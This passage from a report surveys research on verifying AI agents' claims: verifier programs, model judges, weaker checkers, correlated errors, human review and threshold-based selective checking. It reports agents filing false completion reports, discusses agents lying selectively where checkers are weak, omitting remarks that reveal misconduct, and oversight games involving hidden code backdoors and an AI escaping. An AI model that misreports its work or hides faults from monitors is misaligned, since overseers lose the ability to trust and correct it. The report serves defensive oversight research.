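VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion. It had more evidence and used more computing to examine it. The agents, VeriCUA and the screenshot judge all used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the improvement did not come from a more capable model. VeriCUA's true error rate may be lower than the table suggests. It accepted 28 OSWorld tasks that the benchmark had marked as failed, and the researchers estimate that about 18 of these were successes.

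When only a recording is available, the verifier can't go back and open a file. On recorded web tasks, it could not settle 23% of cases and fell back on a single model's initial judgement. It may also find good evidence for the wrong thing if its list of requirements is wrong.

Checks written by models are often too strict. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write programs to check whether an agent had completed a task. The programs were consistently better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones. Most of the wrongful rejections that the researchers analysed came from programs that rejected every solution they were given. Such a program catches every wrong solution but also blocks all useful work. The models sometimes submitted a program without confirming that even one correct solution would pass. Yin and colleagues recommend testing a checker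 on one correct solution and then on others that solve the task differently.

A failed check is easier to trust if someone else can repeat it. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a verifier that runs its own tests on an agent's work and keeps any counterexample as a program. A developer who disputes the verdict can run that program. On 445 records of command-line tasks, the verifier was more accurate than the best model judge in the comparison.

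### Asking another model to judge

A second model can assess almost any claim, including whether a summary is fair or an explanation makes sense. The user gives it the claim and some evidence, such as a log, and it returns a verdict, usually with reasons. Unlike a receipt check, it doesn't need the claim to match a particular field in a record. But it can accept evidence that only looks convincing.

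Zhang and colleagues tested this with dossiers, which were sets of readings meant to show that a network change had worked. They began with six sound dossiers and made four altered versions of each, with a different defect in each version:

- a snapshot that was out of date
- output from a command that was not on the approved list
- a reading that a later one contradicted
- a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a device

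Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, assessed each dossier three times. Both accepted all six sound dossiers and all 24 altered ones each time. A set of fixed rules accepted all the sound dossiers and rejected all the altered ones.

The rules had a large advantage because the researchers wrote them for these four defects. The system's ordinary rules did not cover the defects, so they passed all 24 altered dossiers. The experiment therefore supports writing a rule for any defect that people can define precisely in advance. It does not show that rules are better at finding unfamiliar problems, and a fifth kind of defect might have passed both sets of rules. *VReAct* (2026) points out that a fixed rule gives repeatable answers but passes any error it does not cover.

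Model judges may still be useful despite this result. Both models were well below the most capable available, and judgement depends partly on the checker's ability. How users put the question also matters. The detector that Yang and colleagues built for coding reports caught far more unfaithful claims than the same model did when simply asked to find them.

Repeating a judgement is a poor test of its accuracy, since the models in the network study were consistently wrong about the altered dossiers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model, running in different software, reassess 30 of the research papers for integrity. It passed 12, while the benchmark's official judge had passed six. Each judge was highly consistent with itself, so running either one several times would have given a user little warning that another judge would disagree.

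Users can narrow what they ask a model to judge. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a model investigates an agent's work and must cite a source for each finding. If the finding is an exact value, such as a savings goal of $20,000, a program compares it with the stored figure. If the finding needs interpretation, a separate model sees only the finding and the cited content, so the first model's wider argument cannot influence it. The system rejects a finding if it cannot retrieve the source. It also counts any requirement still undecided when the budget runs out as unmet, so a user who read every unmet requirement as a failure would again be treating "not verified" as "false".

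### Reliability and reach

The most reliable checks tend to cover the fewest claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared several methods on 129 reported results that they had not used for tuning. The model judge, Claude Opus 5.5, received the three best-matching entries from the agent's files.

| Method | Traceable claims accepted (of 94) | Untraceable claims accepted (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Number appears somewhere in the files | 94 | 33 |
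| Model judge | 91 | 11 |
| Rule-based checker | 51 | 6 |
| Both checker and model judge | 51 | 1 |

The rule-based checker accepted about half as many untraceable claims as the model, but also 40 fewer traceable ones. About 89% of the claims each accepted were traceable, so the rule-based checker was no more trustworthy on this measure. Requiring both to accept a claim raised the figure to 98%, because they mostly made different mistakes, but only 52 of the 129 claims passed both checks.

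Reliable checks are narrow because someone has to specify in advance what would count as evidence, which is possible for only some claims. The programmer with the invoice bug can use a record to confirm that the tests passed and a new test to check the fix. But if the agent also says the code is now easier to maintain, no record or re-run can settle that, and she has to rely on someone's judgement.

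Better access to evidence can make this tradeoff less severe. VeriCUA reached a verdict on 45% of the AndroidWorld tasks when Sun and colleagues limited it to what was on the screen, and on 82% when they also let it read files and databases. It accepted three failed tasks in both cases.

Someone still has to match each claim to a suitable check, and models may be bad at this. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested whether models could tell which of 73 criteria for an AI credit agent a program could check mechanically. Every model tended to classify criteria that needed judgement as mechanically checkable, but only 24 criteria needed judgement, so the size of this error is uncertain. If a user relies on a model's classification, a program may pass a claim it cannot test.

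## When the checker is less capable than the agent

When no record or re-run can settle a claim, a checker has to judge it, and the checker is often less capable than the agent. Users tend to give the work to the most capable model they can afford. A second copy of that model could check the work, but it would share the agent's mistakes and might cover for its lies. An operator who worries about this will want the checker to be a trusted model, meaning one the operator is confident will not deceive. It is easier to trust a weaker model, because it may be unable to plan and keep up a deception even if its training has gone wrong. The difference in ability between the agent and its checker is called the capability gap.

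### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

A weaker checker can still do well if checking is easier than doing the task. Solving a hard Sudoku puzzle may require trying many combinations of digits, but checking a finished grid, however clever the solver, only requires confirming that the original digits are still in place and that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9.

To judge whether the conclusion of a long research report follows from the evidence, a checker has to read the sources, weigh them and notice any that the agent left out. This is most of the work of writing the report, and it takes the same abilities. A weaker checker can check details such as whether a quotation appears in its source, but the conclusion can be wrong even if every quotation is accurate.

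Facts fall in between, because a model can sometimes recognise a fact it can't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, for instance that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. During training, they tested whether each model could name the cure and tell the right cure from a wrong one. The models consistently learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, recall collapsed but recognition declined more slowly.

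How much easier a model finds it to recognise a fact than to recall it depends on how much it has read about the topic. A model that has read very little can do neither, and one that has read a lot can do both. Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about stock prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models did best on the widely reported prices and never fully mastered the lottery numbers for any year. A small checker may therefore confirm a well-known fact that it could not have supplied, but it will be little use on an obscure one.

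Facts that change cause a further problem. After the researchers retrained their models with a new answer to a question, the models gave only the new answer when asked, but they still accepted the old one as correct. A checker with this flaw would pass an agent's outdated figure. Wrong answers are also harder to reject when they are plausible, and a capable agent's mistakes are more likely to be plausible. Davidson and colleagues point out that it is much easier to reject the claim that the capital of France is Banana than the claim that it is London.

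### Stronger agents make less visible errors

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models catch each other's mistakes. The study used GPT-4o and 14 open models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training, whose number is a rough measure of its size). Each model both solved problems and checked solutions. The test included 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 in college-level knowledge and 901 in reasoning in ordinary language.

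Every model attempted each problem 64 times. The researchers then took eight attempts per model and problem, half of them correct where possible, and had the models check them. The checker saw the problem and the full written solution, but not the right answer. It reasoned in writing and then gave a verdict.

Most checkers accepted more than 70% of correct solutions, and this share approached 100% as the solver improved. False alarms therefore became rare, but checkers also missed a larger share of wrong solutions. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a far stronger solver than Llama. The catch rate fell similarly in all three subjects and for nearly all checkers.

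A stronger agent also makes fewer errors, so a lower catch rate need not mean that more of them go undetected. If the checker catches 68% of the weaker agent's errors and 17% of the stronger agent's, then 32 of every 100 errors by the weaker agent get through, compared with 83 of every 100 by the stronger one. For every 100 errors the weaker agent makes, the stronger agent has to make 38 or fewer to leave fewer undetected. A stronger agent that is only slightly more accurate could therefore leave its user with more undetected errors than the weaker one would.

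The explanation seems to be that weaker models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which a checker can spot without being able to solve the problem. When a stronger model overlooks a case early on, the rest of its solution tends to follow consistently from the mistake. Zhou and colleagues noticed this in individual solutions, then had a separate model look for surface errors on a larger scale and found that better solvers produced fewer solutions containing them. To catch an overlooked case, a checker may need to solve part of the problem itself.

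Checkers often tried to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which caused false alarms when they got it wrong. They rejected more correct solutions as the problems became harder, and in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the checker's own solution contained a mistake. The share of incorrect solutions they caught showed no clear trend with difficulty. A weak checker can therefore reduce usefulness on hard problems without a matching gain in safety.

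These were self-contained problems with one right answer, and the checkers could use only the text. Most of the models are now old, but Zhou and colleagues found the same decline in catch rates with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with the much larger Qwen3-235B.

### When a stronger checker stops helping

Using a better checker helps on average, because models that were better at solving problems also checked them more accurately. On problems of medium difficulty, accuracy rose steadily with the checker's ability. On hard maths problems, however, it levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%, and on hard problems in the other two subjects it hardly rose at all.

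Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o and the small Qwen2.5-7B as filters, discarding every solution the checker judged wrong. GPT-4o's advantage shrank when problems were very easy or very hard, and when the solver was strong. In those conditions, neither filter raised the share of correct solutions by more than about ten percentage points. A user with a strong agent could therefore pay for a much larger checker and gain very little.

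A weaker agent may sometimes be the better choice. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the difference was 2.5 points. If the weaker agent can do the task and the user is willing to discard some attempts, the user may lose little by choosing an agent whose mistakes are easier to detect.

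A checker can write tests for code instead of relying on its judgement, but a small model's tests may be poor. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) had a compressed 7-billion-parameter model write 50 programs for each task and choose among them using either its own tests or the benchmark's.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Best of 50, by the model's own tests | Best of 50, by supplied tests |
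|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 71.6% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 80.0% | 83.5% | 87.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.1% | 28.0% | 31.4% |
| BigCodeBench | 46.3% | 53.5% | 67.9% |

The model's own tests helped on every benchmark but always less than the supplied ones. The difference was largest on BigCodeBench, where many correct and incorrect programs produced identical results on the generated tests. If a small checker tested the invoice program from the first section with an invoice issued at noon, the test would pass both before and after the fix, so it wouldn't show whether the bug was fixed. These figures compare a small model's tests with the benchmark's, so they don't show how quickly tests get worse as models shrink. But Galanti and colleagues point out that when a model has to write its own tests, compressing it may reduce its ability to check programs as well as to write them.

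### Training a small checker for one job

A small model may do better if its developers train it for one kind of check. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online market in which agents chose memes to post. Some of the memes were harmful, such as those that used slurs or made up claims about public figures. A checker saw the agent's reasoning, the meme and the forum's rules, and decided whether to block the post. GPT-5.1, without special training, caught 33.3% of the harmful choices, and two thirds of its blocks were correct. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash each caught half of the harmful choices, but at least half of their blocks were mistaken.

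The overall accuracy of these three models ranged from 63.2% to 73.7%, close to what a checker would have scored by blocking nothing. Such a checker would have been right about 68% of the time, because the models' published rates imply that about 32% of the choices were harmful. The percentages would also all fit a test with only 19 decisions, six of them harmful, in which case GPT-5.1 caught two of the six.

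Sakib and colleagues then trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 3,029 decisions from the simulation, and it reached 97.5% accuracy. They had not yet tested it with the harm label and risk fields hidden from its input, so it may have partly taken its answers from those fields. On two outside collections of memes, its accuracy was 78% and 58%, compared with 56% and 32% for GPT-5.1.

Although the task was to catch harmful choices rather than false reports, the result suggests that a checker's performance depends on more than its general ability. A similar checker for false reports would need many reports already labeled true or false. The simulation produced its labels automatically, but people had to label the reports from real coding sessions by hand.

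### Checkers that share the agent's errors

If a weaker checker misses too much, a user might switch to one from another company that is as capable as the agent, but capable models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that two models both answered wrongly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, such pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs.

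Kim and colleagues also used models to judge other models' answers, with the judge's own answers as the key. Such a judge passes wrong answers that match its own and fails right answers to questions it got wrong. As a result, the judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

This seems to conflict with the finding that checkers accept nearly all of a strong solver's correct solutions. The difference may be that those checkers read the solver's reasoning. A well-argued solution, right or wrong, can persuade a checker that would have answered differently. If so, showing a weak checker the agent's reasoning would reduce false alarms but cause more missed errors.

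Judges also favour models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The more a model's answers resembled the judge's on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the higher the judge scored it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

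Newer models also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better, for 400 pairs of answers. The three were 91–93% accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By a standard approximation, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, which is 1.4 for these three.

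Pairing a frontier model with a small open model reduced the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five of them to six frontier models, the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the six alone and 93.3% for the best three. On a second set of questions, about safety, the frontier models were less accurate and the mixed group did best.

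A user must therefore choose between a checker similar to the agent, which may share its blind spots, and a weaker one, which may miss what a capable agent can hide. She faces the same choice when she adds a second checker to the one in the example of a thousand claims, which missed 10 of 50 false claims. If the two checkers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of false claims, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)). The table applies this formula using correlations from the study by Hossain and colleagues. Those correlations come from comparisons of answers, so the results for false reports are only illustrative.

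| Second checker | Misses on its own (of 50) | Correlation | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent | 10 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Equally good, similar model | 10 | 0.56 | 6.5 |
| Weaker, catches half | 25 | 0.07 | 5.7 |
| Much weaker, catches 17% | 41.5 | 0.07 | 8.8 |

A second checker that catches only half of the false claims is slightly more useful here than a second strong model, because its mistakes differ from the first checker's. But if its catch rate drops to 17%, as Qwen2.5-72B's did with the stronger solver, it catches only about one false claim that the first checker missed.

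A checker may make the same mistakes as the agent even if it is a different type of system. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and decision models, another kind of automatic judge, although disagreement among the human raters could explain some of them.

### Human reviewers

Human checkers may know things about a project that no model has seen, but they can miss errors in work that looks competent. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how often pull requests by agents and by people duplicate code that a project already has. Duplicated code usually works and passes its tests, so a reviewer will probably notice it only if she knows the rest of the project or looks for it. The duplication causes trouble later, when someone fixes a bug in one copy but not in the other.

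The study used a model to score how closely each new function in a pull request resembled existing functions, and took the highest score for each request. Across 617 pull requests to one project, the average score was 0.287 for agents' requests and 0.153 for people's, a ratio of 1.87. Simpler measures, such as the number of lines added, differed very little between the two groups.

Huang and colleagues then ran an emotion classifier on human reviewers' comments in a larger set of 3,858 pull requests. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral or joyful, and less often angry or disgusted, than comments on people's work. The researchers infer that because the agents' code looks plausible, reviewers check that it works but fail to notice the duplication.

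However, reviewers' tone is weak evidence that they miss duplicated code. A reviewer can politely ask for duplicates to be removed, and people may feel less need to be angry with a program. The study shows that agents' code has a flaw that is easy to overlook, but the researchers measured duplication in one project and tone across many, and they did not count how many duplicates the reviewers caught.

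Reviewers may judge agents' work better if they have more information about it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners, recommends that projects make four things visible before a reviewer spends time on a pull request: the use of AI, the supporting evidence, the risks and the person responsible.

### Deliberate lies

Apart from the meme study, these results concern honest errors or ordinary flaws from models that had been given no reason to mislead the checker. Lies could be harder to catch because an agent can choose where to lie. Suppose a checker catches 95% of false claims about test results and 20% of false claims about design. If four in five honest errors concern test results and the rest concern design, the checker catches 80% of honest errors. If an agent lies only about design, the checker catches 20% of its lies.

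An agent may also leave out remarks that would reveal its misconduct. When Sakib and colleagues showed models 92 memes in isolation, the models called 81 of them harmful. In the market, under pressure to earn enough to survive, the models acknowledged harm in their reasoning for only 49 of the same memes. The researchers caution that what the models wrote may not reflect what they recognised. Either way, a checker that reads the reasoning has less evidence to work with.

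Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested deception directly and related the results to the capability gap. They had models of varying ability play four games in which one side tries to get past the other. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

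| Game | Task of the overseer | As general ability rises | Estimated success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | Only overseers improve | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Both sides improve, deceivers faster | 10.0% |
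| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Only overseers improve | 9.4% |

The success rates are estimates from lines fitted to the results. They assume a chain of checks in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues used the number of steps that gave the highest success rate. A debate judge who guessed would be right half the time, so debate is less of an exception than it looks.

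These rates are low, but the study doesn't show that stronger models hide their lies better. In the code game, stronger models won more often because more of their hidden faults worked. Once a fault worked, a stronger model was no more likely to get it past the checker. In maths, by contrast, the better solver's honest errors were harder to catch. However, the researchers had told the models in the code game to deceive, and the faults were simple enough that a person would often have found them obvious. A model that deceived on its own initiative in a large project might hide a fault much better.

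Some lies are easier to catch than honest errors because a record contradicts them. If the log shows two failed tests and the agent reports that all of them passed, a simple program can detect the lie however capable the agent is. Similarly, fixed rules beat model judges at finding known defects in network records. The capability gap matters most for claims that can't be checked against a record. A user can send the doubtful ones for a thorough check, but this can miss lies that seem convincing.

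## Choosing which claims to accept, reject or check thoroughly

A user who can't check every claim thoroughly needs a rule for choosing which ones to check. She can start with a quick check, such as having a small model read the log and estimate how likely a claim is to be true. She can then accept the claims that look safe, reject the ones that look wrong and check the rest thoroughly. A thorough check is a slow, demanding test whose result she treats as final, such as reproducing the invoice bug by hand. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) derives the thresholds for accepting and rejecting claims.

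### Two thresholds

In their model, the cheap check gives each claim a score W between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the claim is more likely to be true. A policy turns the score into one of three actions: accept, reject or check thoroughly. Three measures describe how well the policy does:

- **Wrong acceptance:** the share of false claims that it accepts without a thorough check.
- **Wrong rejection:** the share of true claims that it rejects without a thorough check.
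- **Frequency of thorough checks:** the share of all claims that it sends to a thorough check.

If thorough checks never err, the first measure is the share of false claims that get through, and the second is the false-alarm rate.

The user sets how much each kind of mistake matters by giving wrong acceptance a weight λ₁ and wrong rejection a weight λ₂, while the frequency of thorough checks has a weight of 1. The best policy has the lowest weighted sum. Kiyani and colleagues prove that if the scores are calibrated, so that 70% of claims with a score of 0.7 are true and likewise for every other score, a best policy needs only two thresholds. It rejects claims below the lower one, accepts claims above the upper one and checks those in between.

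The proof compares the cost of the three actions for a single claim. A thorough check costs 1. Accepting a claim with score W is a mistake with probability 1 − W, and its expected cost is (λ₁/α₀)(1 − W), where α₀ is the share of all claims that are false. The division by α₀ is there because λ₁ applies to a share of the false claims, and each false claim is a larger part of that share when there are few of them. Rejecting the claim is a mistake with probability W and has an expected cost of (λ₂/α₁)W, where α₁ is the share of claims that are true. The best policy takes the cheapest action each time, so its average cost per claim is

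mean of min{1, (λ₁/α₀)(1 − W), (λ₂/α₁)W}

As the score rises, accepting gets steadily cheaper and rejecting gets steadily more expensive. Each becomes as costly as a thorough check at one point, and those two points are the thresholds:

- lower threshold = α₁/λ₂
- upper threshold = 1 − α₀/λ₁

Suppose 20% of an agent's claims are false, λ₁ is 4 and λ₂ is 8. Then λ₁/α₀ is 4/0.2 = 20, so accepting one false claim is as bad as doing 20 thorough checks. λ₂/α₁ is 8/0.8 = 10, so rejecting one true claim is as bad as doing 10 checks. The user should reject claims that score below 1/10 = 0.10, accept those above 1 − 1/20 = 0.95 and check the rest. The table applies these thresholds to 1,000 claims with invented scores.

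| Score | True claims | False claims | Cost of accepting each | Cost of rejecting each | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 735 | 15 | 0.4 | 9.8 | Accept |
| 0.40 | 60 | 90 | 12 | 4 | Check (cost 1) |
| 0.05 | 5 | 95 | 19 | 0.5 | Reject |

The 150 thorough checks cost 150, the 15 false claims the user accepts cost 300, and the 5 true claims the user rejects cost 50. The total is 500, or 0.5 per claim, half the cost of checking every claim thoroughly.

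This saving depends heavily on how much harm a false claim does. If accepting one is as bad as doing 100 thorough checks, rather than 20, the upper threshold rises to 0.99, and the 750 claims with a score of 0.98 now need a thorough check too. The total is then equivalent to 950 thorough checks, only 5% less than checking everything. If mistakes are little worse than a thorough check, the middle band disappears and the user should never check a claim thoroughly.

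The formula leaves out the effort spent on the quick check, which runs on every claim. If each quick check takes a tenth as much effort as a thorough one, it adds 100 to both totals. In the second case, the user would then do better to skip the quick check and check every claim thoroughly.

Software that screens an agent's actions can use the same two-threshold rule. In *SafeHarness* (2026), fixed rules give each tool call a risk score, such as 0.95 for deleting a database. The system approves low-risk calls, blocks high-risk ones and sends those in between to a model.

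### Calibration and sharpness

A quick check can be calibrated and still not reduce the number of claims the user has to check thoroughly. If 80% of claims are true and the quick check gives every claim a score of 0.8, its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help her tell one claim from another. With the thresholds above, she would have to check all 1,000 claims thoroughly. She would also have to do so if the quick check gave half the claims 0.9 and the other half 0.7, even though those scores would separate claims that are more likely to be true from those that are less likely.

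To reduce the number of thorough checks, the scores also have to be sharp, meaning often close to 0 or 1. But sharp scores are dangerous if they aren't calibrated. If only 80% of the claims with a score of 0.98 are true, the user accepts all of them expecting 2% to be false, when 20% are.

Kiyani and colleagues measured both properties on maths problems of three difficulty levels. GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions, and DeepSeek-Chat did the quick check by scoring them.

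| Difficulty | Solutions that were correct | Mean score, correct solutions | Mean score, incorrect solutions | Median distance of scores from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 92.2% | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.496 |
| Level 3 | 82.7% | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.495 |
| Level 5 | 47.9% | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.342 |

On the easiest problems, half of the scores were below 0.004 or above 0.996, so a user with thresholds of 0.10 and 0.95 could decide at least half of the cases without a thorough check. On the hardest problems, half of the scores were between 0.158 and 0.842, so the user would have to check at least half of the cases thoroughly.

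The scores were also a little too low on average. Combining the figures in the table gives a mean score of about 0.86 on the easiest problems, where 92% of solutions were correct, and about 0.44 on the hardest, where 48% were. A user who treated these scores as accurate probabilities would run some thorough checks that she didn't need.

### Learning the thresholds from experience

To calculate the thresholds, the user has to know what share of claims is false and trust that the scores are calibrated. Both can change when the agent gets a new kind of task. Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that requires neither. The user sets a limit for wrong acceptance and another for wrong rejection, and the algorithm adjusts its two thresholds as it goes:

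1. It gets a score for the new claim from the cheap check.
2. If the score is between the thresholds, it calls the thorough check and follows the verdict.
3. If the score is above the upper threshold or below the lower one, it usually accepts or rejects the claim immediately. With a small probability, it calls the thorough check anyway and follows that verdict.
4. After each thorough check, it adjusts the thresholds.

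The upper threshold moves only when a thorough check finds that a claim is false. If the claim scored above the threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − L)/q. Otherwise it falls by ηL/q. Here L is the user's limit for wrong acceptance, η is the step size and q is the probability that the claim would get a thorough check. With a limit of 5%, a step size of 0.01 and random checks on a tenth of the claims above the threshold, a false claim found there raises the threshold by 0.095. A false claim in the middle band, where q is 1, lowers it by 0.0005. The rises and falls balance when the share of false claims that score above the threshold equals the user's limit, which is 5% in this example. The lower threshold works in the same way, but it moves only when a claim turns out to be true.

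Dividing by q corrects for the claims the algorithm didn't check. If it checks one in ten of the claims it would otherwise accept, each false claim it finds in that sample represents about ten false claims.

Without the random checks, the algorithm's mistakes could go undetected. Suppose an update to the agent makes its reports more polished, and the quick check starts to give nearly all of them a score of 0.97. If the upper threshold is 0.95, the algorithm accepts them without a thorough check, so it gets no evidence that some are false and no basis for raising the threshold.

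Fewer random checks save money but slow down learning. A related system in *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) needed about 70 rounds to certify that its error rate was within the limit when it checked every round, and about 705 when it checked one in ten.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each error rate stays below the user's limit plus a margin. The proof makes no assumptions about the claims, the agent or the quality of the cheap check. For wrong acceptance, if N is the number of false claims so far, q the lowest probability of a random check and δ the chance that the guarantee fails, the margin is

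(1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(Nq)) + ln(4/δ)/(3Nq)

The margin is large unless N is very large. With a step size of 0.05, random checks on a tenth of claims and a 5% chance of failure, the margin is 0.94 after 200 false claims. With a limit of 5%, the algorithm is then guaranteed only to accept fewer than about 99% of false claims. After 20,000 false claims, the margin is 0.07 and the guaranteed rate is about 12%. If 1% of an agent's claims are false, it would need to make two million claims to reach 20,000 false ones.

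In the experiments, the error rates came much closer to the limits than the theory guarantees. With both limits at 5%, the final rates were between 4.3% and 5.4% on maths and Sudoku. However, the step sizes and starting thresholds differed between experiments, and a user with a new kind of task wouldn't know in advance which values to choose.

Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, got much worse results from the same algorithm. They used two small open models as cheap checks, one at a time, on four sets of questions in maths, logic and general knowledge. With a limit of 20%, the algorithm accepted between 26% and 84% of wrong answers. On one set of maths problems, the small models gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83. These results are consistent with the theorem, because the margin is wide over a few hundred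 wrong answers, but a user with a poor cheap check may exceed her limit for a long time.

Hajihashemi and Shen propose an extension that learns which of several quick checks to use. It also combines each check's score with a second signal, the share of the model's other answers to the same question that agree with the one being checked. Both error rates stayed below 20% on all four sets, with thorough checks on 15–25% of answers. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the second signal. Agreement between answers can expose random mistakes, but an agent could defeat this signal by telling the same lie every time.

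### How many thorough checks the algorithm saves

Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, where one wrong digit usually makes the puzzle unsolvable. GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, and DeepSeek-Chat scored each digit. For the thorough check, a program compared the digit with the solution.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Thorough checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
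| Always check thoroughly | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Algorithm, both limits 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Algorithm, both limits 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Algorithm, both limits 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Algorithm, both limits 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Cheap checks only | 33.6% | 0 |

With limits of 1%, the algorithm used 46% fewer thorough checks than constant checking and solved almost as many puzzles. The table shows that extra checks help much less once there are about two per puzzle. Going from no thorough checks to 2.06 per puzzle raises the share solved by 8.5 percentage points, or about four points per check, while going from 2.87 to 5.32 adds only 1.1 points, or less than half a point per check. Even constant checking leaves most of the puzzles unsolved, because a checker can reject a wrong digit but can't supply the right one.

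On the hardest maths problems, the algorithm solved 60% with 2 thorough checks per problem, while thoroughly checking every claim solved 63.5% with 2.8. The algorithm used 29% fewer thorough checks but solved 3.5 percentage points fewer problems, a smaller saving and a larger loss than on Sudoku. This is because the scores separate correct claims from incorrect ones less clearly on hard problems. More scores therefore fall between the thresholds for accepting and rejecting a claim, and accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the number of thorough checks.

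This makes the method less useful for difficult work, where a thorough check is likely to take the most effort and be most needed. The method may save even less effort as agents improve, since quick checks catch a smaller share of a strong agent's errors.

### Selective checking of agents at work

Sudoku moves and maths answers are simpler than the work people give to agents. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested selective checking on 500 real software problems. A small model with 4 billion parameters scores each action a coding agent proposes. If the score is high enough, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, it proposes alternatives and the small model picks the best.

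| Agent and method | Problems solved | Steps checked | Cost relative to no checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, no checks | 75.5% | 0% | 1.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, selective | 77.2% | 3.4% | 1.09 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, agent checks every step itself | 75.3% | 100% | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no checks | 72.6% | 0% | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, selective | 74.3% | 3.6% | 1.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agent checks every step itself | 72.7% | 100% | 3.99 |

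The gains of about 1.7 points are not much larger than the spread of 0.5 to 1.4 points that Zou and colleagues report for the individual figures. The researchers also count the small model as free to run. The difference in cost between selective and constant checking is much clearer.

Checking every step sometimes made the agent solve fewer problems. In one version, tested on 202 of the problems, the agent solved 72.3% when the small model checked about 0.5% of the steps and 67.2% when it checked all of them. The small model can be wrong, so each check risks replacing a good action with a worse one. This can't happen in the model with two thresholds, because its thorough check is always right. The small model had also trained on alternatives that differed clearly from each other, whereas an agent's own alternatives may differ only slightly.

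The choice of which steps to check also matters. In a preliminary test, the agent solved 76.6% of the problems when it compared alternatives only in the final phase of its work (4% of steps), and 75.0% when it did so at every fifth step (21% of steps). Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be due to chance. The checker in these experiments chose between actions without testing the agent's claims about them, so the results are better evidence about which steps to check than about how many false reports checking would catch.

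*CoVeR* (Roh and Han, 2026) studies agents that answer questions by searching for several facts. After each search, a model rereads all the evidence and decides whether the agent has enough to stop. This takes a lot of compute, and early on the agent often clearly doesn't have enough. For example, if the question is which of two directors died first and the agent has found only one of them, the model doesn't need to check the evidence.

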